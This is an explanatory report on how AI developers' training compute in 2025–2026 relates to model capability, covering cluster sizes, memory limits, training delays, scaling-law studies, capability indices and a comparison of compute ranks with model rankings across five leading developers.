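Chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly. Each chip processes part of the training text, and the group then combines its corrections to the model before continuing. If the links between chips are slow, the chips sit idle. A developer whose chips are spread over dozens of buildings may therefore be unable to carry out a single training run as large as its total compute suggests.

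The largest data centres have grown about as fast as the world's stock of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year.

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forecast on an online forum, gives the sizes and costs of leading training systems. A leading system in 2024 had 100,000 H100s and cost $5 to $7 billion. One in 2025 had 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and cost $7 to $11 billion. For 2026, the forecast was a system at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 chips at a cost of $35 to $45 billion.

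The first phase at Abilene, with 100,000 chips, was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at that time, two-fifths of its fleet. Anthropic may therefore have been able to do a larger training run at one site than OpenAI could at Abilene, despite having fewer chips overall. But OpenAI could have had larger clusters elsewhere, and fast links between campuses can make several sites work as one. According to the forecast, linking sites this way is especially practical for reinforcement learning.

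The size of Anthropic's largest site probably did not limit the training of most of its 2026 models. At 35 percent of peak 8-bit speed, the Indiana campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four days. A real run would use fewer chips for longer, but the calculation suggests that Anthropic could have carried out much larger runs than it did.

### Memory and very large models

Serving a model requires memory as well as speed. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each takes one byte, a trillion parameters need one terabyte of memory. The chips must read many of these parameters again for every fragment of text they generate, and they need more memory to track each user's conversation. A large model therefore must be spread across several chips with very fast links between them.

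The number of chips that can be linked this closely depends on the maker:

- Nvidia's standard H100 server links 8 chips, with 0.64 terabytes of memory in total.
- Amazon's largest Trainium2 system links 64 chips, with about 6 terabytes.
- Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips, with about 13 terabytes.
- Google links its TPUs in groups that can run to thousands of chips.

Storing the weights of a five-trillion-parameter model would take eight H100 servers. The model would barely fit in the Amazon system, but would leave more than half of a GB200 rack's memory free. A model generates text more slowly when it has to be spread over many separate groups of chips. This also slows reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts.

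Late in 2025, some forecasters argued that these differences had determined which developers could offer models with several trillion parameters. Google DeepMind had its TPUs and Anthropic had both TPUs and Trainium2, so both could run such models at a reasonable cost. OpenAI depended on Nvidia and would have to wait until it had enough GB200 racks in 2026.

The history of GPT-4.5 fits this argument. Outsiders generally believe it was a very large model. OpenAI charged far more for it than for its other models and withdrew it from its developer API in July 2025, less than five months after release. A model that was slow and costly to run on H100 servers would probably have been withdrawn early too.

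Other evidence suggests that memory made large models more expensive but did not rule them out. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, reportedly with about three trillion parameters, when most of its chips were H100s and similar chips in small groups. OpenAI also seems to have had many newer chips by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had about two Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, for every three of the previous generation. With a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, that implies roughly 400,000 Blackwell chips. The mix is only inferred from Nvidia's sales, and many of the chips would have arrived too late to affect a model released in 2025.

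Forecasts based on these limits have also changed quickly. The June 2025 forecast used the same reasoning about linked chips to name Google and OpenAI as the only companies that clearly had enough suitable compute that year. It ranked Anthropic lower because it assumed that the groups of Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier were only slightly larger than Nvidia's groups of eight. Within six months, other forecasters had put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Neither Google nor Anthropic published the size of its late-2025 models, so outsiders could not check either forecast. Memory limits probably affected the price and speed of the largest models in 2025, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they determined which companies could offer one.

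### From delivered chips to a released model

New chips take months to affect the models the public can use. According to the June 2025 forecast, a one-gigawatt site like Abilene needs at least nine months of construction and another two to three months to install the chips. A training run as long as GPT-4.5's would bring the total to about 14 to 17 months, not counting reinforcement learning and safety testing.

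xAI went through the later stages quickly. Colossus 1 began operating in August 2024. The company finished pretraining Grok 3 there around the start of January 2025 and released it in February, six months after the site opened. Grok 4, which probably used the same pretrained model with far more reinforcement learning, followed in July. The same building thus produced one leading model after six months and a stronger one after eleven.

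The delay is longer for chips still on order. In October 2026, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. Deliveries begin in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If the first chips arrived in January 2027, installation took six weeks to six months, and pretraining took as long as it did for GPT-4.5, the run would finish between about May and December 2027. These chips therefore could not affect what Anthropic's unreleased models could do in late 2026.

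Renting a finished site removes most of the delay. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the chips there had been running for well over a year. A forecaster who assumed a year's delay for every large deal would have expected the effects of this one much too late.

Epoch AI found that training runs for leading models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It does not expect runs to grow far beyond nine months, because developers that start later can use better chips and methods. Beyond some length, a run produces a model that is out of date when it finishes. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in training compute would have to come from more or faster chips.

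Because of these delays, a model released today was trained on the fleet of chips its developer had some months ago. If the fleet quadruples every year, it doubles in six months. An outsider who judges a new release by the developer's current number of chips will overestimate the compute used to train it, and may underestimate what the company is already training.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

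In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not have enough compute for its customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes outages and limits on how much paying customers could use the company's models. When Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own.

Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, because a company could go bankrupt if demand then fell short. According to Axios, he had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a time than take that risk. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for text from AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate it.

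A shortage like this could slow the next model if the company took chips from research to keep its customers. There is some evidence that customer demand affected when Anthropic trained its models. A source told Axios that the company scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. At night, chips that had been answering requests could be used to train a new model. This changes when research happens but does not necessarily reduce the total amount.

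The prospectus suggests that Anthropic protected research's share of its compute and let customers wait. Serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from about 40 percent in 2025. R&D took more than half of the $8.9 billion total, so Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025. The figures for the two years come from different kinds of source, and a half-year total could hide a few weeks in April when research lost capacity to customers. But if Anthropic had moved much of its research capacity to customers for long, their share of the spending should have risen rather than fallen.

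Anthropic then eased some of the shortage with expensive short-term contracts, some with smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. If each dollar of revenue required as much compute as before, the compute needed to serve customers would have grown by the same proportion. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term compute as new data centres dedicated to it open.

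## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Once a developer has decided how much compute to use for pretraining, it can forecast the loss quite accurately by training a series of smaller models and extending the trend. OpenAI built much of the GPT-4 project around such forecasts. Forecasting what the finished model will be able to do is much harder, and harder still for an outsider, who also has to guess the compute.

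### The scaling law for pretraining loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, all now at Anthropic, and their colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version that separates the size of the model from the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

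- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Most sentences could continue in several reasonable ways, so no model can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
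- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text.

Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some made-up but plausible constants show how the gains shrink. Suppose α and β are both 0.3, and the developer always increases parameters and text in the same proportion. Ten times the compute then gives 3.16 times as much of each, and the last two terms of the formula shrink to 3.16^−0.3, or 71 percent, of their previous size. If E is 1.70 and the two terms add up to 0.60 at 10²² FLOP, the loss falls as follows.

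| Training compute (FLOP) | Last two terms | Total loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.60 | 2.30 | |
| 10²³ | 0.42 | 2.12 | 0.18 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.21 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.06 |

The last step takes a thousand times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by about a third as much. The formula covers only the loss, so it can't be used to tell whether the last step adds less ability. A small fall in loss could still make the difference between failing and solving a hard problem.

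The constants also apply to only one way of training, and they change with better data or a better model design. Developers also often train a smaller model on more text than is most efficient under the formula, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different losses. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, correct for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same loss.

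### Compute and test scores in 809 models

Most people want to know whether a model can answer difficult questions or write working software, and the loss does not tell them directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, skip the loss and relate training compute to test scores. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

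ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + company + model

In this equation, y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, 1 for 73 percent and 2 for 88 percent. Log-odds suit test scores because they can rise without limit while the score never passes 100 percent. The period term measures how much models of a given size improved across the industry, presumably because methods spread. The company term measures whether one developer consistently gets higher scores than others from the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

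The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That takes a model from 50 to 69 percent, or from 90 to 95 percent.

To find out why the best models improved, Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30 percent), with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (85 percent).

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
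|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than 100 percent of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size, date and developer. Mertens and colleagues divided up each model's performance in the same way and attributed 77 percent of Llama 2's and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

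This percentage describes what happened when training compute rose about 5,000-fold in roughly two years. It doesn't describe differences between leading developers, none of which has anything like 5,000 times as much compute as another.

Compute mattered much less for the differences among all 809 models, explaining 32 percent of the variation in their scores. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, it explained 45 percent. Company effects explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included, although their introduction gives a range of 14 to 18 percent. Between 32 and 47 percent of the variation was specific to individual models.

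### Differences in compute efficiency

An effect of size x raises the score as much as multiplying the compute by 10^(x/0.79), so any of these effects can be expressed as a gain in compute efficiency. On this measure, shared progress made models 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft, which specialised in small models, was about 60 times as efficient.

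The same conversion gives about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but these figures are very uncertain. The sample has only a handful of models from each company, and the standard errors are almost as large as the effects. The study therefore does not establish which of the three used its compute best.

Efficiency also varied widely within companies. With company and date accounted for, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much training compute as a model at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. On a test of difficult mathematics, it would have needed 186 times as much.

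The 41-fold figure probably overstates how much a company's flagship models differ in efficiency. The sample includes 770 models adapted from 211 downloadable ones, some for purposes that MMLU-Pro does not test. Errors in estimated compute also appear as differences in efficiency.

Such mistakes can be large for closed models, whose developers do not publish their training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models, including about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and time used to train GPT-4.5 implies only about 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. At 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the middle of that range, compute would have risen about 300-fold since Llama 2, and the increase would contribute about 2.0 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. GPT-4.5 would also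 look more efficient. Compute would still be the largest contributor, and it remained so when they repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates.

Some other published estimates of training compute can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the models' scores, so a test using those figures would find a relationship that Epoch AI had already assumed.

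### What a lead in compute is worth

Suppose that the whole of OpenAI's 1.46-fold lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 passed into the final training run, and that the two companies were otherwise equal. A test on which Anthropic's model scored 50 percent would then give:

0.79 × log₁₀(1.46) = 0.13, or a score of about 53 percent for OpenAI's model

Now suppose that the companies used the same amount of compute, but one model was 41 times as efficient as the other:

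0.79 × log₁₀(41) = 1.27, or a score of about 78 percent for the more efficient model

A 41-fold efficiency gap between two flagship models would be extreme, but a small fraction of that would reverse the ranking. If Anthropic were 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI, it would have the better model despite its smaller fleet.

The compute lead may matter even less among larger models from major developers. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 models in this group, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With that slope, OpenAI's model would score 52 percent.

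Growth in compute over time affects scores much more than the gap between these two companies does. If a developer quadruples its training compute in a year, a score of 50 percent rises to 62 percent even with no improvement in methods. Compute is therefore much better at predicting that next year's models will beat this year's than at predicting which company will have the best model.

### Why particular skills are harder to predict

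The smooth relationship between compute and loss often disappears when researchers look at individual test questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where it breaks down. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's predictions into a mark:

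1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester compares this probability with those of the other answers on offer, and ignores everything else the model could have written.
3. The model gets the mark if the correct answer has the highest probability of those on offer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability at the first step rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. At the second step, the share fell to about 40 percent. It fell again when the tester recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong.

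A model's test score is hard to forecast from training compute because one would have to forecast how the probability of each wrong answer changes with compute, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the question because it gives the correct answer a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability still.

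Schaeffer and colleagues used small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and their explanation applies to multiple-choice tests. Tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a computer network, have other sources of unpredictability. A government trying to predict one dangerous skill has less evidence to use than a company trying to predict roughly how good its next model will be overall.

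### The best score for a given budget

Compute might still limit what a model can do, even if it cannot predict a particular model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates such limits from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. The limit for a given amount of pretraining compute is the score that only the best 2 percent of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP the limit was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, 54 percent on difficult mathematics problems and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

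The researchers checked whether the limits last by fitting them to models from one period, usually three months, and comparing them with models from the next. If a limit holds, 98 percent of the new models should score below it. On four of the six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. But a share of 96 percent would still mean that twice as many models beat the limit as expected. Taking compute into account reduced the average error only moderately, from 3.6 percentage points to 2.2.

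Mathematics was the main exception, because its limit kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the best score for a model of that size rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. These figures hold model size constant but not training compute, so some of the improvement may have come from training small models on much more text.

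The difference between the two tests makes sense if pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and later training teaches it to reason. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. A forecast of a new model's mathematical ability based on compute and last year's models would therefore probably be too low.

### How a capability index is built

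Combining many tests averages out some of the noise in each. It also helps with another problem, which is that a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside marks for guessing, the expected score is an S-shaped curve:

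score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model two units better scores 88 percent. Models six and eight units better both score above 99 percent, so a harder benchmark is needed to distinguish them. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from the scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

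Ho and colleagues used these capability scores and estimates of training compute to work out how fast methods were improving. They found that developers needed about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The figure of 7.5 from Mertens and colleagues covers about 19 months, or 3.6 times a year. This rate is probably lower because they left out reasoning models, which benefited most from reinforcement learning, and counted each company's own methods separately.

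At either rate, a moderate lead in compute looks short-lived. If methods improve sixfold a year, a 1.46-fold compute advantage equals about two and a half months of progress. If they improve 3.6-fold a year, it equals about three and a half months. A company whose methods are a few months ahead of its rival's could therefore make up for having a third less compute.

An index has weaknesses too. Developers can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it more useful, and few benchmarks resemble messy real work. A single number also hides differences between skills, so two models with the same score could be very unequal at hacking or biology. But the index may quickly show a change in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of that pace within two to three months.

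### Compute or release date

Training compute grows and methods improve over time, so the date alone might predict how good the best models will be. Pimpale and colleagues compared predictions based on the date with predictions based on compute, using 38 models. They repeatedly fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the test scores of newer ones.

Across the whole range of models, compute was the better predictor, with a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for release date. Companies release large and small models at the same time, so the release date is weak evidence about any one of them.

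The result was different for the best models of their time. Pimpale and colleagues predicted these models' scores either directly or in two steps, first forecasting a general measure of ability and then converting it into a test score. One measure summarized several benchmarks, similar to a capability index. The other was a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

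| Method | Typical error using compute | Typical error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through benchmark summary | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |

The date predicted capabilities better than compute did with either two-step method. Compute reflects only the size of the training run, while the date also reflects improvements in methods. However, few leading models were available for testing, so small differences in the table mean little.

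Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They based these forecasts only on release dates, because most leading developers no longer published their training compute. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple set of tools, and 87 percent with the best available tools.

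Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of a set of tasks with simple tools and 62 percent with the best public system built around it. Training compute doesn't explain the difference, because the model was the same in both cases. Even a perfect estimate of a model's training compute would leave that much uncertainty in a forecast of what its users could do with it.

A forecast based on the calendar date is the same for every developer, so a government can use it to estimate when a skill will arrive but not which developers will have it.

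### How reinforcement learning weakens the forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. Both studies therefore describe a relationship that held when pretraining used almost all of a model's training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the new reinforcement learning methods let a model perform as well as one trained without them on ten times as much pretraining compute. If the model with more pretraining scored 50 percent on a test, a prediction based only on pretraining compute, using the slope of 0.79, would put the other model's score at 31 percent, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies that it would also score 50 percent.

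Pretraining loss does not fully predict a model's score on Anthropic's own capability index. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article on Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Adding the compute for reinforcement learning to the total solves only part of the problem, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can have a very different effect from one spent on pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the success rate on the tasks a model practises follows an S-shaped curve that levels off:

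R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent reaches 40 percent at C_mid and 56 percent with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase raises it only to 59.6 percent.

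A developer can estimate this curve from the early part of a run and predict the rest. An outsider doesn't know the curve's ceiling or how far along it the developer is. The same number of extra chips could add 16 percentage points to the success rate or fewer than 4.

The amount of reinforcement learning a model receives does not show which of its skills have improved. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests of other skills, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other skills. These models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, and leading developers train on a far wider range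 of tasks, which may make the effects on other skills more consistent.

Reinforcement learning probably also explains why progress sped up while training compute grew slowly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. By the Mertens slope, a threefold increase would raise a score only from 50 to 59 percent.

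In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this period to be short. Compute for reinforcement learning was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further growth would require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that training runs would soon start growing quickly again, which would make total compute more informative. At Anthropic, this growth had mostly not happened by the end of 2026. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that many of the year's Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

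## Have the developers with the most compute had the best models?

OpenAI, which probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, had the best public model for much of 2026. Among the other developers, having more compute was only loosely associated with having better models, and the association weakened during the year. Anthropic was third in compute but had the highest-scoring public model by June. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic, but its models were months behind.

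### Compute ranks and model ranks

The table compares each developer's compute rank at the end of 2025 with the best score among the models it had released by each of four later dates. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

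| Developer | Compute rank, end of 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 155.1 (1st) | 161.7 (1st) | 161.7 (2nd) | 161.7 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 153.1 (2nd) | 154.6 (3rd) | 154.6 (3rd) | 157.1 (3rd) |
| Anthropic | 3 | 150.0 (3rd) | 155.9 (2nd) | 162.5 (1st) | 162.5 (1st) |
| Meta | 4 | 133.0 (5th) | 152.6 (4th) | 152.6 (4th) | 155.2 (5th) |
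| SpaceXAI | 5 | 146.9 (4th) | 152.1 (5th) | 152.1 (5th) | 156.2 (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and averages zero when they are unrelated:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

In August, the five companies' ranks by compute and by model quality differed by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.6. The correlation was 0.9 in December and April, and 0.7 in June.

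Five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Of the 120 ways to order them, 21 agree with the compute ranking at least as well as August's model ranking did, so a random order would match that well about one time in six.

The ranks are also uncertain. If Anthropic had more compute than DeepMind, which the estimates allow, August's correlation rises to 0.8. If DeepMind had more than OpenAI, it falls to 0.5. The model scores also have wide 90 percent intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so the order of these two models in June and August could easily be wrong.

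The delay between installing chips and releasing a model also complicates the comparison. Chips that a developer had at the end of 2025 would mostly have affected models released around the middle of 2026, so June and August are the fairest dates. Yet compute ranks matched model ranks better in December, when those chips had barely had time to affect any models, probably because the same companies had been rich in compute, staff and money for years. By November the 2025 compute ranks were out of date, because Anthropic had been renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre since the spring.

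A rough calculation shows how large the differences between models should have been. Suppose that training compute quadruples each year and better methods make each operation six times as effective. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, and this growth produces the 14-point rise in the index. If one developer has r times as much compute as another and puts the same share of it into its models, its lead should be:

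expected lead = 14 × ln(r) / ln(24) points

| Developer | OpenAI's compute advantage | Expected OpenAI lead | Actual lead, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.10× | 0.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Anthropic | 1.46× | 1.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Meta | 1.75× | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |
| SpaceXAI | 2.83× | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |

Only SpaceXAI's gap is close to what would be expected from its compute. OpenAI's expected lead over Anthropic is smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score, so the index could not reliably detect it even if compute mattered as much as assumed. If training compute had not been growing, each expected lead would be about three-quarters larger, and DeepMind and Meta would still be further behind than expected from their compute.

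### OpenAI's memo and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI said it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts of future capacity and planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI called its growth "materially ahead and widening" even if Anthropic reached the top of that range.

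The memo was mainly about products. OpenAI argued that a company short of compute would struggle to serve its customers and develop new services. Anthropic's outages that spring supported the argument. OpenAI did not say it would have the better model, although an investor could easily have inferred that.

The forecast of a widening lead now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, and some forecasts put the two companies' year-end capacity in the same range, which would leave OpenAI with little or no lead. Neither company has published its year-end figure. OpenAI could not have included the SpaceX deal in its forecast, because Anthropic signed it a month after the memo.

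Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the same month as the memo, and limited access to selected organisations. The company tracks its models on its own version of the capability index. A straight line fitted to the scores of eight earlier Claude models rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate.

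The size of the jump is uncertain. *Epoch AI*, an online reference note about the organisation, says that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it assumed the change began. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal variation.

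Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and gave no details. Outsiders suspected that Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models and had used more training compute. If so, Anthropic got ahead by devoting a larger share of its smaller supply of compute to one model, and compute still mattered a great deal.

The new class of model looked less exceptional on the public index. Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was the first model of the Mythos class that anyone could use. It scored 162.5, half a point above Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry. GPT-5.5 Pro had been 1.6 points above the trend when OpenAI released it in April. Mythos Preview was a big step for Anthropic partly because the company had previously been behind OpenAI.

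### How the lead changed hands

Anthropic's Fable 5 kept the top position on the public index through the summer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took it in early September with a score of 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra's lead came from mathematics. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

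Other tests gave slightly different results. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of new models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the two models tied on both its general index and its coding index. Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task as Fable 5.1 on the general index. The company also reported scores of 33 percent for Astra and 26 percent for Fable 5.1 on a test of professional documents.

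By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied with Astra at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra's score had risen three points since September without any change to the model, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above Astra. A five-point gap is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names them as the top two models on Epoch AI's index.

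Which model is better depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its general index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

OpenAI had the most compute, and it led or tied for the lead for a little over seven of the ten months before Fable 5.2 appeared. Guessing that the developer with the most compute was ahead would have worked much better than picking one of the five at random. But OpenAI was already ahead when the year began, so someone could have made the same guess without knowing anything about compute.

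### Earlier predictions from hardware

Forecasters have also tried to predict future models from particular clusters of chips. In late 2024, when Amazon was building a very large cluster of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, a participant in an online forum calculated that it would equal about 250,000 H100s. The participant expected it to produce models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in mid to late 2025, ahead of every rival except possibly Google.

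The forecaster correctly expected Anthropic to have a huge cluster, but Anthropic did not take the lead in 2025. Its best model that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 150.0 in November, just after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. The forecaster probably also overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

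The June 2025 forecast that only Google and OpenAI clearly had enough suitable compute did better at first, since those two had the best public models at the end of the year. Six months later the forecast was no longer a useful guide, because Anthropic had passed both.

Late in 2025, other forecasters expected Google and Anthropic to benefit from chips that could run very large models cheaply, while OpenAI waited for newer Nvidia systems. But OpenAI set the next three records on the public index, in February, March and April 2026. If Mythos Preview really was a very large model, it is some evidence for the forecasters' view. They may have been right about who could build such a model first but wrong to expect size to decide the ranking.

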